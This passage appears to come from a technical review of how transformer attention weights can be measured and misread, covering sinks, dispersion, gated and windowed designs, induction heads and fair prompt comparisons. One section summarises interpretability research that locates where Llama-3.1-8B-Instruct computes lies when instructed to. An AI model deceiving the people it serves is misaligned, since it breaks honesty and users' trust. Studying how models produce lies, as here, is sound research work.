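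$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4}\right) \approx 52\%$$

The other three tokens have shares of 27%, 15% and 6%. Adding layers increases the first token's share further. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) analyses this effect for attention without residual connections, where the first token has all the influence in the limit of infinite depth.

Real models don't behave like this, because the residual stream also carries each position's own vector forward. If each layer keeps half of the old vector and takes the other half from attention, the shares in the four-token example become 26%, 19%, 16% and 39%. This is a U shape, in which the first and last tokens have more influence than the middle two.

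Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives the same shape for long texts. Let $x$ be a token's position as a fraction of the prompt's length. After $H$ layers of uniform attention without residual connections, the density of influence is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

The predicted curve is flat across the prompt for one layer, but with more layers it rises steeply towards the start. Residual connections add a spike at the final token. An untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model had this U shape with or without rotary position encoding, the usual way to encode how far apart two tokens are. The trained version kept the overall shape, with extra spikes where one document ended and another began.

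*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much each layer of a trained model keeps of its input and how much it takes from attention. In the paper's theory, causal masking pulls influence towards the start of the prompt. Stronger residual connections pull it towards the end, as do position encodings that favour recent tokens, such as ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to distance. The paper compares these predictions with the measured influence of each position in ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. On average, the attention-only theory misplaced influence by 62% of the prompt's length, and the paper's theory by 9%.

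All of this concerns influence that builds up over many layers, which differs from a head's attention weights. In the four-token example, the weights were uniform throughout, so their entropy was at its maximum even though the influence was uneven. This difference also makes Chowdhury's claim that this geometry is the true origin of attention sinks doubtful, because the U shape exists before training, when attention is still nearly uniform, whereas sinks appear only during training.

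The attention weights themselves also have a position bias. Chowdhury cites work by Hsieh and colleagues, who found that attention was U-shaped, higher at the start and end of the text than in the middle, regardless of the text's relevance. Subtracting this bias helped models use the middle of long texts. Moving an instruction from the middle of a prompt to the end could therefore raise its attention mass without changing its wording.

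### Long prompts

Suppose all of a head's scores lie between $m$ and $M$, and call the range $D = M - m$. The largest possible numerator in the softmax is $e^M$, and the denominator has $n$ terms of at least $e^m$ each. For every position $j$,

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}} \le \frac{e^M}{n\,e^m} = \frac{e^D}{n}$$

If the range of attention scores stays fixed, every weight must shrink towards zero as the prompt grows. For example, if one token in a prompt of $n$ tokens scores 5 above the others, which all score the same, its weight is $e^5/(e^5 + n - 1)$.

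| Tokens in the prompt | Weight on the top token | Entropy (nats) | Effective positions | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 2.51 | 12 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 6.40 | 601 | 0.93 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 11.51 | about 99,400 | 0.9995 |

The query matches the top token equally well in all three cases, and the head's attention goes from fairly concentrated to almost uniform only because there are more other tokens. Dividing the entropy by $\log n$ doesn't correct for this, since the normalized entropy rises too. To keep a weight of 0.60, the top token's lead would have to grow from 5 to 7.3 at 1,000 tokens and to 11.9 at 100,000.

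*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that this eventually happens in any transformer of the usual kind whose heads all attend to the whole text. The vocabulary is finite, so the vectors that enter the first layer lie in a bounded region. Each layer is continuous and maps a bounded region to another bounded region, however long the text is. The scores in every head therefore have a fixed maximum range, so the inequality above applies. Researchers call the effect dispersion.

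How long a text must be before dispersion matters depends on $D$, so the theorem alone doesn't give a length. Veličković and colleagues ran about 4,000 tokens of computer code through two Gemma models. The range averaged 5.7 in the 2B model and 5.8 in the 7B model, though individual heads in the 7B model varied from 0.09 to 32.7. At 4,000 tokens, a head with a range of 5.7 can give no token more than about 7% of its attention. To give the first token 80%, a head needs a range of at least 9.7. Dispersion therefore matters in practice at ordinary lengths for an average head, but not for every head.

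The researchers also trained a single head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It attended sharply to the right item at those sizes, but its attention spread out as they kept doubling the number of items. When they asked Gemma 2B for the maximum of longer and longer lists, the entropy of its first-layer heads rose. Adding 500 words of instructions to a prompt should therefore increase entropy somewhat through length alone, so measuring the effect of the wording requires a control prompt of the same length.

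The proposed remedies either sharpen the scores or remove weak positions. Veličković and colleagues suggest an adaptive temperature, which rescales a trained model's scores to make its attention sharper, and describe it as an ad hoc fix. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) builds length into the softmax. Its experiments let a small model learn a separate multiplier for each text length, and the learned multipliers grew roughly with $\log n$. If a head multiplies its scores by $c \log n$, a token that leads all the others by $\Delta$ gets the weight

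$$\frac{n^{c\Delta}}{n^{c\Delta} + n - 1}$$

This goes to 1 rather than 0 as the text grows, provided that $c\Delta$ is greater than 1.

Another option is to replace softmax with α-entmax, which can give weak positions a weight of exactly zero (*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, 2025). The entropy then depends on how many positions keep any weight, and adding irrelevant text doesn't necessarily raise it. *DashAttention* (2026) proves that keeping only the $k$ highest scores before the softmax also prevents dispersion. Entropies from a model with one of these remedies are therefore not comparable with those from an ordinary model, especially on long prompts.

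### Designs that change the meaning of a weight

Much of the evidence on sinks comes from models in which every layer uses ordinary softmax attention over the whole text, but many recent models don't do this.

Some layers may attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, which saves computation. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes five such layers for each global one. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes OpenAI's open-weight models as alternating between global layers and layers with windows of 128 tokens. Among newer models, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes windows of 128 tokens, and *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes windows of 2,048.

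A head with a window of 128 tokens can't have an entropy above $\log 128$, or 4.85 nats, while a global head on a prompt of 10,000 tokens can reach 9.21. Normalized entropy should therefore use the number of positions the head can attend to, not the length of the prompt. Text outside the window gets no attention from that head, however relevant it is, though its information may still reach the final token through other positions and layers.

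A window can also change how attention is divided among the parts of a prompt still within reach. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), researchers gave Gemma-4 some text, then an image, then a question. When the image took up about 1,080 tokens, the opening text was out of reach in the windowed layers, and the image got 51% to 60% of the question's attention there. When they cut the image to 261 tokens, the text came back into the window and took 37% to 49%, while the image's share fell to between 14% and 19%. Much of the larger image's share was due to the text being out of reach, so a high share alone doesn't show that the model strongly favored the image.

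Other models provide a resting place that isn't a token. The gpt-oss models add a learned term to the softmax denominator, as does the model in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). With a learned number $b$ for each head, the weights become

$$\tilde a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

The new weights sum to less than 1, and *InfiX-V1* (2026) compares the missing part to attention on a virtual token, which lets the head output almost nothing. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that each new weight equals the ordinary softmax weight times a factor $g$ between 0 and 1. Because $g$ is the same for all positions, the relative weights of the tokens don't change.

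The entropy formula does go wrong if someone applies it to these weights directly. Since $\tilde a_j = g a_j$, it gives

$$-\sum_j \tilde a_j \log \tilde a_j = g\,(H - \log g)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the ordinary weights. Suppose a head attends uniformly to 100 tokens but $g$ is 0.1. The formula returns 0.69 nats, which looks like attention to two tokens, although the true spread is the maximum of 4.61. Dividing the weights by their sum fixes this, and $g$ is worth reporting separately because it shows how active the head is.

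The learned term doesn't always remove the ordinary sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still finds first-token sinks in the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, and they rise and fall as windowed and global layers alternate. It tentatively suggests that because the learned term has no value vector, the model still uses the first token to add a constant to its output. This explanation doesn't fit easily with results from the small models of Gu and colleagues, where an extra key with a zero value vector replaced the sink entirely. The results may differ because the score of an extra key varies with the query, whereas the learned term in gpt-oss is constant for each head.

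Output gates scale a head's output after the weighted average is computed. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply the output by a set of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the residual stream at the current position. In their experiments, gating reduced the average attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce the effect in models of about a million parameters, so it may depend on scale.

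*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the gate leaves the softmax unchanged. The attention weights still sum to 1, but they are harder to interpret. In an ordinary model, a large weight on the first token is a useful sign that a head is contributing little. In a gated model, a head can contribute little with any pattern of weights, because a gate near zero removes its output. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) reports average gate values of only about 0.11. A change in entropy between two prompts could therefore come from heads that contribute almost nothing, which can be checked by recording the gate values along with the weights.

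Some layers have no softmax weights to measure. Rizwan and colleagues report that 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3, a model with a million-token context, use linear attention. Such a layer stores a fixed-size summary, updates it at each token, and reads from it with the query. Researchers can sometimes calculate how much each earlier token contributes to the result, but these contributions can be negative and need not sum to 1, so Shannon entropy doesn't apply. An "average attention entropy" for this model would describe only the other 24 layers, all of which have output gates.

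*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps softmax but changes what the weights refer to. In one of its two kinds of attention layer, the model compresses each group of neighbouring tokens into a single key and value, and the query attends to a limited number of these groups and a small window of recent tokens. We can't assign a group's weight to any one token in it. If the end of an instruction and the start of a document fall into the same group, the attention on the instruction has no exact value.

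## What can concentrated or diffuse attention tell us about the information used?

Suppose two prompts have the same length and template, and one head's attention from the final token is clearly more concentrated in the first. We still don't know what the head is doing there, because concentrated and diffuse attention each have several plausible explanations, and we need a further measurement to tell them apart.

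| Pattern | What the head may be doing | What would support this |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Fetching a particular item | The weight follows the item when it moves, and the head's output carries information about it |
| Concentrated | Resting on an attention sink | The weight stays put when the text changes, and the head adds little to the residual stream |
| Concentrated | Attending to a fixed place, such as the previous token | The weight stays at the same distance when the words change |
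| Diffuse | Averaging over many relevant tokens | Most of the weight is on relevant tokens, and switching the head off changes the answer |
| Diffuse | Splitting its weight between rival candidates | A few tokens have similar scores, well above the rest |
| Diffuse | Finding no match | The scores are all about equal, whatever the tokens are |

### Fetching, resting and habit

Chen and colleagues observed that the consistently concentrated heads of Qwen3-0.6B attended mostly to sinks and nearby tokens, while the diffuse heads picked out particular tokens across the whole prompt, often ones that mattered for the answer. They judged this by inspecting examples, but it fits the larger drop in performance when they switched off the diffuse heads. In this model, low entropy seems to reflect default attention to sinks or nearby tokens more often than a successful search for relevant information.

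Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B by the kind of token it went to, using passages of 2,048 tokens from novels. Sinks received 60% of it. (Oskin defined sinks broadly, as the first 64 positions, line breaks, and any position with more than 5% of a passage's attention.) The rest went to these places:

| Destination | Share of non-sink attention |
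|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% |
| Content words further back | 18.4% |
| Function words further back | 17.3% |
| Earlier occurrences of the current token, and their neighbours | 5.9% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, quotation marks and the like | 5.8% |

The final token of a prompt that ends in a question might attend to distant content more than a typical token in a novel does, but local attention is still a large part of what heads do. Few heads specialized in one kind of attention. Oskin used finer categories than these, and for the median head, the largest category held only 23% of its non-sink attention.

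Researchers can distinguish attention that retrieves information from attention that follows a fixed pattern by changing the text and checking whether the attention moves. *Induction Meets Biology* does this with models trained on protein sequences.

*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) disrupts the input and measures how much each head's attention changes. Heads that attend at a fixed distance hardly change, while heads that respond to content change a lot. Entropy wouldn't separate the two, because fixed-distance heads and heads that find repeats both tend to have low entropy.

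A head can also be selective without mattering much. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examines a transformer that makes predictions from tables. Two heads in its first layer had almost the same normalized entropy, between 0.22 and 0.24. Switching off one had the largest effect in the experiment, while switching off the other had almost none.

### Induction heads

Induction heads are the clearest case of concentrated attention that retrieves information. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes them in detail. Suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" early on and ends with "Marie". An induction head at the second "Marie" attends to "Curie" and makes the model more likely to write "Curie" next.

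This requires two heads in different layers. At "Curie", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and adds to the residual stream the information that "Marie" came just before. At the second "Marie", the induction head computes a query that matches keys containing this information, so "Curie" gets a high score and most of the weight. The induction head's value and output matrices then carry the identity of "Curie" to the final position. The lookup depends on the earlier head, even though that head always attends one token back, whatever the text is.

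Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, so that meaning and grammar can't guide the attention. They score each head on whether it attends to the right place (prefix matching) and whether it raises the probability of the token it attends to (copying). Three heads from a 13-billion-parameter model show why both scores are needed.

| What the head does on ordinary text | Prefix matching | Copying |
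|---|---|---|
| Copies repeated text | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translates between languages | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Matches abstract patterns | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head attends to the right place more reliably than the copying head but promotes the token there much less. The researchers guess that later layers process the translation head's output further. The pattern-matching head worked on lines that each followed one of four templates, such as a month and then an animal. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines with the same template, so for "January bird" it attended mainly to lines like "April fish" and not "grey bird".

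It is less certain how much a model's use of context depends on induction heads. In small models without MLPs, removing these heads eliminated almost all of the advantage that a longer context gives in predicting the next word. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) separates induction heads from function vector heads, which carry a representation of the task that a set of examples demonstrates. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports the argument that function vector heads matter more for learning from a few examples. The two claims can both be true, because learning from a few examples is a different measure from better prediction in longer texts.

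Some induction heads match more than words. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining attention heads and uses it on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one poem, a head matched a rhyme by attending from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its query responded to the vowel sound in "gleam", and its key responded to a line break after a similar sound. The head then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head copies a word. A list of the most attended tokens would show only a line break, which is easy to dismiss as formatting.

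### Diffuse attention

Attention weights can't distinguish many good matches from none, because softmax only compares scores with one another. Adding the same number $c$ to every score changes nothing:

$$\frac{e^{s_j + c}}{\sum_i e^{s_i + c}} = \frac{e^c e^{s_j}}{e^c \sum_i e^{s_i}} = a_j$$

Ten tokens that all match the query well get a weight of 0.1 each, and so do ten that all match it badly.

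An attention sink helps here because its score provides a reference point for the other tokens' scores. Suppose the sink scores 5. If ten other tokens score 8 each, together they get 99.5% of the attention. If they score 0 each, they get only 6%, and the head's attention looks concentrated because no other token scored highly. If we left out the sink and rescaled, each of the ten tokens would have a weight of 0.1 in both cases. This is another reason to report the sink's share separately.

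To test the effect of spreading a head's attention arbitrarily, Oskin took the weight on the sinks and divided it equally among the 64 most recent tokens. In the two layers tested, this harmed the model's predictions more than switching the head off did. At least for those heads, averaging over irrelevant tokens is therefore worse than contributing nothing.

Averaging over relevant tokens can be essential. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, scattered short records through a long text and asked models how many there were. They measured attention from the last token before the number, when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Their score for each head combines the attention mass on the records, $M$, with how evenly the head divides it among the $N$ records:

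$$B = \frac{M \exp(H_R)}{N}$$

Here $H_R$ is the entropy of the records' shares of that mass, so $\exp(H_R)$ is an effective number of records. A head that spreads a mass of 0.6 evenly over ten records scores 0.6, and one that puts the same mass on a single record scores 0.06. A head that spreads its attention over irrelevant text also scores low, even though its ordinary entropy is high.

In Qwen3-8B, switching off the 32 heads with the highest scores changed the model's count by an average of 54.5% of the true number. Switching off random heads in the same layers changed it by 4.0%. For a Gemma model, the figures were 24.7% and 6.0%. This is good evidence that these heads gather the information and that their diffuse attention doesn't mean the search failed.

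The method works poorly when there are many records. In texts of only 1,000 tokens, median accuracy across 12 groups of models fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. Shan and colleagues suggest that noise builds up as the heads combine more records. When the models listed the records one by one before answering, their heads concentrated on the next record at each step, and accuracy improved. The better attention pattern therefore depends on whether the model has to use all the records at once.

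We know less about how candidate tokens compete for attention. A head could follow the rule "attend to A if it is there, otherwise to B" just by scoring A higher than B. Luger and colleagues note that they examined only one pair of positions at a time, which would miss any such rule. We learn something from deleting a candidate only if we also check the model's answer. If two tokens each have a weight of 0.45 and we remove one, any softmax will raise the other to about 0.82, even if neither token affects what the model writes.

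### How much a position contributes

A large attention weight can have a small effect if the value vector is short. For example, a weight of 0.6 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, while a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5, about eight times as long.

Direction matters too, because contributions that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone combine all three factors in a "contribution weight". If $\tilde v_j$ is the value vector after the output matrix and $o$ is the layer's total output at the position, then

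$$c_j = \frac{o \cdot (a_j \tilde v_j)}{\|o\|^2} = a_j \times \frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o\|} \times \cos(o, \tilde v_j)$$

The contribution weights, summed over all positions and heads, come to 1. Unlike attention weights, they can be negative. Here is an invented example with one head and three tokens, whose output is (0.44, 0.30):

| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | Contribution weight |
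|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | (−0.1, 0) | −9% |
| Second | 10% | (5, 0) | 78% |
| Third | 30% | (0, 1) | 32% |

The token with the most attention works slightly against the output, and the one with the least attention supplies most of it.

In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained only 5.5% of the variation in contribution weights. With the first token excluded, they explained 45%, and attention weights and direction together explained 83%. These figures show how much attention weights miss, but not whether contribution weight is the better guide to what a model uses. To test this, Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed the value vectors of the tokens that each measure ranked highest or lowest. Across four models, removing the top-ranked tokens damaged predictions most when they were ranked by contribution weight, and removing the bottom-ranked tokens damaged them least. Raw attention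 weights gave the worst ranking.

Sinks show most clearly the gap between how much attention a token receives and how much it contributes to the output. In the models that *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) examines, the sink's value vector was typically only 5% to 30% as long as others in the same head. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* reports that, in models whose layers all attend to the whole input, sinks within an image took 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output's size. But in Gemma-4's windowed layers, sinks in the image had value vectors of ordinary length, so it is safer to measure the value vectors than to assume they are short.

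Even a short value vector may be useful. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's value vector points slightly away from the others, and that shrinking it towards zero made Llama-3.1-8B's predictions worse. They suggest that it cancels the combined effect of many small, unhelpful attention weights. A head that attends mostly to the first token may therefore still help the model's predictions.

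The same check works for whole heads. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) notes that a head can look active from its attention weights while its output is close to zero. One of its measures counts a head as inactive if the average length of its output is below a set fraction, such as 10%, of the average for its layer.

### A position is not its word

Luger and colleagues describe an early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. It attends from one line break to the previous one. They found that, on a wider range of text, the head also attends between the parts of years and between the parts of long words. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", for example, and the head attends from "776" to "1". In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret". The head's queries, keys and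 outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, which suggests that the behaviours are distinct.

All three behaviours can produce concentrated attention, so a change of prompt could switch the head from one behaviour to another with little change in the entropy of its attention. Knowing the three behaviours isn't enough to fully predict the attention either. The head attends strongly within a year only for years from 1000 to 1986, which the researchers found only by trying every year in the same sentence.

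Another head attends between places and people. The researchers tested it on 185 sentences that listed five cities and stated that all of them were in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others, compared with 20% expected by chance. Here, stronger attention from a country to a city is a sign that the city is not in that country, though readers might naturally assume the opposite.

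The head's learned matrices explain this. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have somewhat similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of +0.17. After the head turns these vectors into queries and keys, the similarity is −0.47 for the country's own cities and close to zero for foreign cities. A country's own cities therefore get low scores. The pattern was less clear on ordinary text, and Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does.

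In one example from ordinary text, the head gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The text was about a trip to Zambia and had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. A head in an earlier layer had attended from "a" to that name and added Zambia features to the residual stream at "a". The later head was therefore comparing Ivory Coast with Zambia, although the word "a" has nothing to do with either.

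When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With Lusaka, Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. This supports the explanation, but less strongly than the full drop suggests. The median for 51 other African countries was 0.27, so most of the drop would have happened with a typical replacement. It is therefore better to compare Zambia's 0.08 with 0.27 than with 0.87.

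Cases like this make it risky to add up attention by type of word. Oskin treats distant function words, which receive 17.3% of the non-sink attention, as carrying no content the head needs. But some of them may hold information from elsewhere in the text, as "a" did.

### Information at the template tokens

Chat template markers can hold such information too. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct questions such as what the capital of Australia is and told it to lie. They disabled parts of the model and scored how well it still lied, averaging over 200 examples.

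Disabling the MLPs at the template markers in the first 15 or so layers, five layers at a time, made the model much worse at lying, and it often told the truth instead. Blocking attention from the markers to the subject, such as "Australia", had the largest effect around layer 10, and blocking their attention to words such as "lie" had the largest effect around layers 11 and 12. Disabling the final token's own attention had its largest effect around layer 13. The markers probably combine the subject with the instruction to lie first, and the final token then reads the result from them. Someone who measured only the final token's attention mass on "Australia" and "lie" could therefore badly underestimate how much those words mattered.

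The last step is the least direct, because disabling all of the final token's attention also removes information from positions other than the markers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers blocked only the final token's attention to the markers and found a similar pattern in somewhat later layers.

The same interventions had much less effect when the model was telling the truth, and Huan and colleagues conclude that the model uses the markers this way only when lying. The comparison doesn't establish this, because a lie requires the model to combine an instruction with a fact and avoid the obvious answer, and a request for Australia's second-largest city might use the markers in the same way. Possible answers also appeared in intermediate layers at the markers before the model gave one, but this happened with truthful answers too.

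### One job, several heads

Huan and colleagues had to switch off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads before it lied no more often than it makes ordinary mistakes. Other research also suggests that a single head is often the wrong unit to study.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained substitutes for the attention layers of an 18-layer model. Each substitute has many features, and each feature moves one kind of information and can use a mixture of several heads' attention patterns. When the researchers limited every feature to one head, the substitute needed two to four times as many active features to match the original equally well, and more of the features attended between seemingly unrelated tokens. They present these results as preliminary.

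In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), He, Wang and colleagues trained another kind of substitute for the small model Pythia-160M. They counted how many of the original heads were needed to account for 90% of each learned unit. About half of the units needed one head, a quarter two, and a quarter three or more.

Both results depend on how well the substitute reflects the original, because training could split one head's function into parts or merge the functions of several heads. Luger and colleagues also suspect that some features are spread across heads, but say they have no confirmed example from a real language model.

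If heads do share jobs in this way, averaging their attention weights can be misleading. Suppose one head divides its attention equally between tokens A and B. A second head gives all its attention to A, but writes A's information with the opposite sign and at half the strength. The two contributions from A cancel, so together the heads add only B's information to the residual stream. Yet the average attention weight is 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B. Jermyn and colleagues found many features with mixed signs, which attend positively to the current token and negatively to the one before. Adding up what all the heads write from each position would reveal such cancellation.

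## How can two prompts be compared fairly?

Two prompts can produce different attention because they differ in length, in the position of the question or in a single repeated word, not just in meaning. Researchers can correct for some of these effects afterwards, but it is safer to write prompts that differ only in the thing being tested.

### Changing one thing

Every condition should use the same questions. If the questions with a role prompt are longer or harder than those without one, the difference in attention may come from the questions rather than the role.

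Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, matches prompts unusually closely. Each prompt has a table that pairs languages with letters, a passage in one of the languages, an instruction, and the word "Answer:". Only the instruction changes. In one version, the model must give the letter paired with the passage's language, so it has to recognise the language. In the control, it must say whether the passage contains a question mark, and the table stays in the prompt even though the model doesn't need it.

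Mazaheri measured how strongly the residual stream near the end of the prompt pointed to the name of the passage's language. When only one of the two prompts contained the table, which includes the language's name, the difference between the prompts on this measure was 26% larger. Someone who didn't know about the table would have mistaken this for a stronger effect of the task.

To compare attention, Mazaheri rewrote the instructions so that each had 14 tokens and the last nine were identical. When the task required the language, the typical head in layer 39 shifted its attention towards the passage 1.9 times as much as the typical head in three other layers, measured from those nine tokens. However, one of the other layers shifted more than layer 39 when attention was measured from the final token alone. A result for the last several tokens of a prompt may therefore not hold for the final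 token.

Equal length matters because raw entropy depends on how much text a token can attend to. Li and colleagues found that tokens with high raw entropy seemed to draw on more distant text, but the pattern weakened when they looked only at the first 512 tokens of each answer, because part of it had come from position and context length.

Even a one-word change to a prompt can alter more than one thing. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used 36 sets of short Dutch stories. In one, Megan eats a yellow pear but not a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. "Again" is wrong here, but the earlier mention of an apple can make it seem right. In the comparison version, the green fruit is also a pear. The researchers measured each attention head's entropy at "again" and found differences between the versions, mostly in the later layers of a medium-sized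 GPT-2 model.

At "again", the model's attention can depend on whether the story has mentioned two different fruits or the same fruit twice, but not on whether the story turns out to make sense, because the model has not yet processed the final "apple".

### What counts as neutral text?

Adding a role or a request to be careful makes a prompt longer than the plain version. The usual solution is to include a neutral control, a third prompt whose added text has a similar length and form but lacks the meaning being tested. Comparing the neutral prompt with the plain one then shows the effect of adding any text at all, and comparing the meaningful prompt with the neutral one shows what the meaning adds.

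Good neutral text is hard to write. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, needed uninformative replacements for task instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They tried three kinds:

- sequences of tokens that the model finds about as likely as the real instruction
- passages from Wikipedia of about the same length and probability
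- instructions for a different task, matched in the same way

The researchers ranked heads by their effect on the answer, and the heads most important for following instructions were nearly the same with all three. This is reassuring, but attention entropy could be more sensitive to the choice among them.

It is worth choosing prompts whose text is about equally probable, because odd text attracts attention. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted several kinds of message while models worked on tasks, including a message with scrambled words. The scrambled message received the most attention but had no effect on the model's behaviour. Scrambling keeps the length and vocabulary the same but makes the text surprising, so it can create a difference in attention that has little to do with the lost meaning. The study measured attention over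 the last 50 generated tokens, so the result may not apply exactly to the final token of a prompt.

The wording of the meaningful prompt can also affect the comparison. *Compared to What?* (2026) discusses experiments that change a patient's gender in a medical prompt. A researcher could add "patient gender: female" or change the pronouns, and the model might respond differently to the two edits even though the gender is the same. The paper therefore compares the effect of changing the gender with the effect of harmless rewording. For attention, this means writing several versions of the role prompt and several neutral texts, then checking whether attention differs more between the two groups than within them.

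*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a test on a comparison known to have no true effect, between two samples of answers from the same model. Comparing two samples this way wouldn't work for attention at the end of a prompt, because the same prompt gives the same attention weights each time. Comparing two neutral texts would be a better test. If the analysis finds a "significant" effect between them, it will probably find one between any two prompts.

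### Prompts that don't line up

Real questions vary in length, so token 40 might be a name in one prompt and a comma in another. Averaging the attention on token 40 across these prompts is meaningless.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) solves this by labelling spans by role. In a prompt about how long a war lasted, "war" is labelled as the subject. "Black Plague" gets the same label in another prompt, although it has more tokens. The researchers add up the scores within each span and then average over prompts. Their scores estimate how much each connection in the model affects the output, but the same method works for attention weights, where the sum is the attention mass on the span.

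A drawback of sums is that a connection with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections in a small GPT-2 model by total effect and again by largest effect, and 17.5% of the top 1% differed. Rankings by the same method on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.6%. For attention, it makes sense to report the largest weight in a span as well as the span's mass.

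### Paired differences

Attention entropy often varies much more between questions than between prompting conditions, so it is better to compare two prompts question by question. Suppose five questions have entropies of 2.0, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0 and 6.0 nats with a plain prompt, and 2.1, 3.2, 4.1, 5.2 and 6.1 with a prompt that assigns a role. The averages are 4.00 and 4.14. The entropy rose by 0.1 or 0.2 for every question, and if we average these five differences, the standard error (the typical error due to the choice of questions) is about 0.02. If we treat the two sets of entropies as unrelated groups, the standard error of the difference is about 1.00, and the same increase of 0.14 looks like noise.

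Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this method for comparing scores on the same questions. If $d_i$ is the difference for question $i$ and there are $n$ questions,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(d)}{n}}, \qquad \text{Var}(d) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

The second formula assumes that both conditions have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and $\rho$ is their correlation. Pairing removes a share $\rho$ of the variance, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third at this correlation, but Miller's formula gives one half.) *Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)* (2026) adds routing tags to prompts and uses paired differences to compare the last prompt token's attention to keywords.

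Related questions also tend to give similar results, for example when a study asks ten questions about each document or words each question in five ways. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* therefore resamples each question together with all its paraphrases when it estimates uncertainty.

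### Why heads are not a sample

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads gives 1,024 entropies for a single prompt. Comparing two prompts by running a statistical test on their two sets of 1,024 numbers makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) uses rats to explain the mistake. The experimental unit is the smallest thing that a researcher can assign to one condition or another. If someone measures two rats ten times each, there are 20 measurements but only two rats, and the extra measurements give more information about those two rats but not about rats in general. Lazic tests whether the rats come from a population with a mean of 50. The p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect) is 0.00000027 if the test treats the measurements as independent, and 0.287 if it averages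 them for each rat first.

A researcher can give a question a role prompt or a neutral one, but can't give different attention heads different prompts, because all the heads process the same text. The prompt is therefore the experimental unit, and in a paired design each question supplies one difference. Lazic points out that two rats are never exactly alike, so enough measurements will always show that they differ. Similarly, changing a prompt's wording almost always changes the attention weights. To find out what role prompts do in general, we need more questions and wordings.

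### Many heads, many false alarms

Looking at heads one at a time is fine if each test uses the questions as its sample, but then there are many tests. At the usual 5% level, a head with no real difference still has a 5% chance of appearing significant. With 1,024 such heads, we should expect

$$1{,}024 \times 0.05 \approx 51$$

false positives. Fifty-one "role-sensitive heads" would look like a discovery, and someone could probably find a story for several of them.

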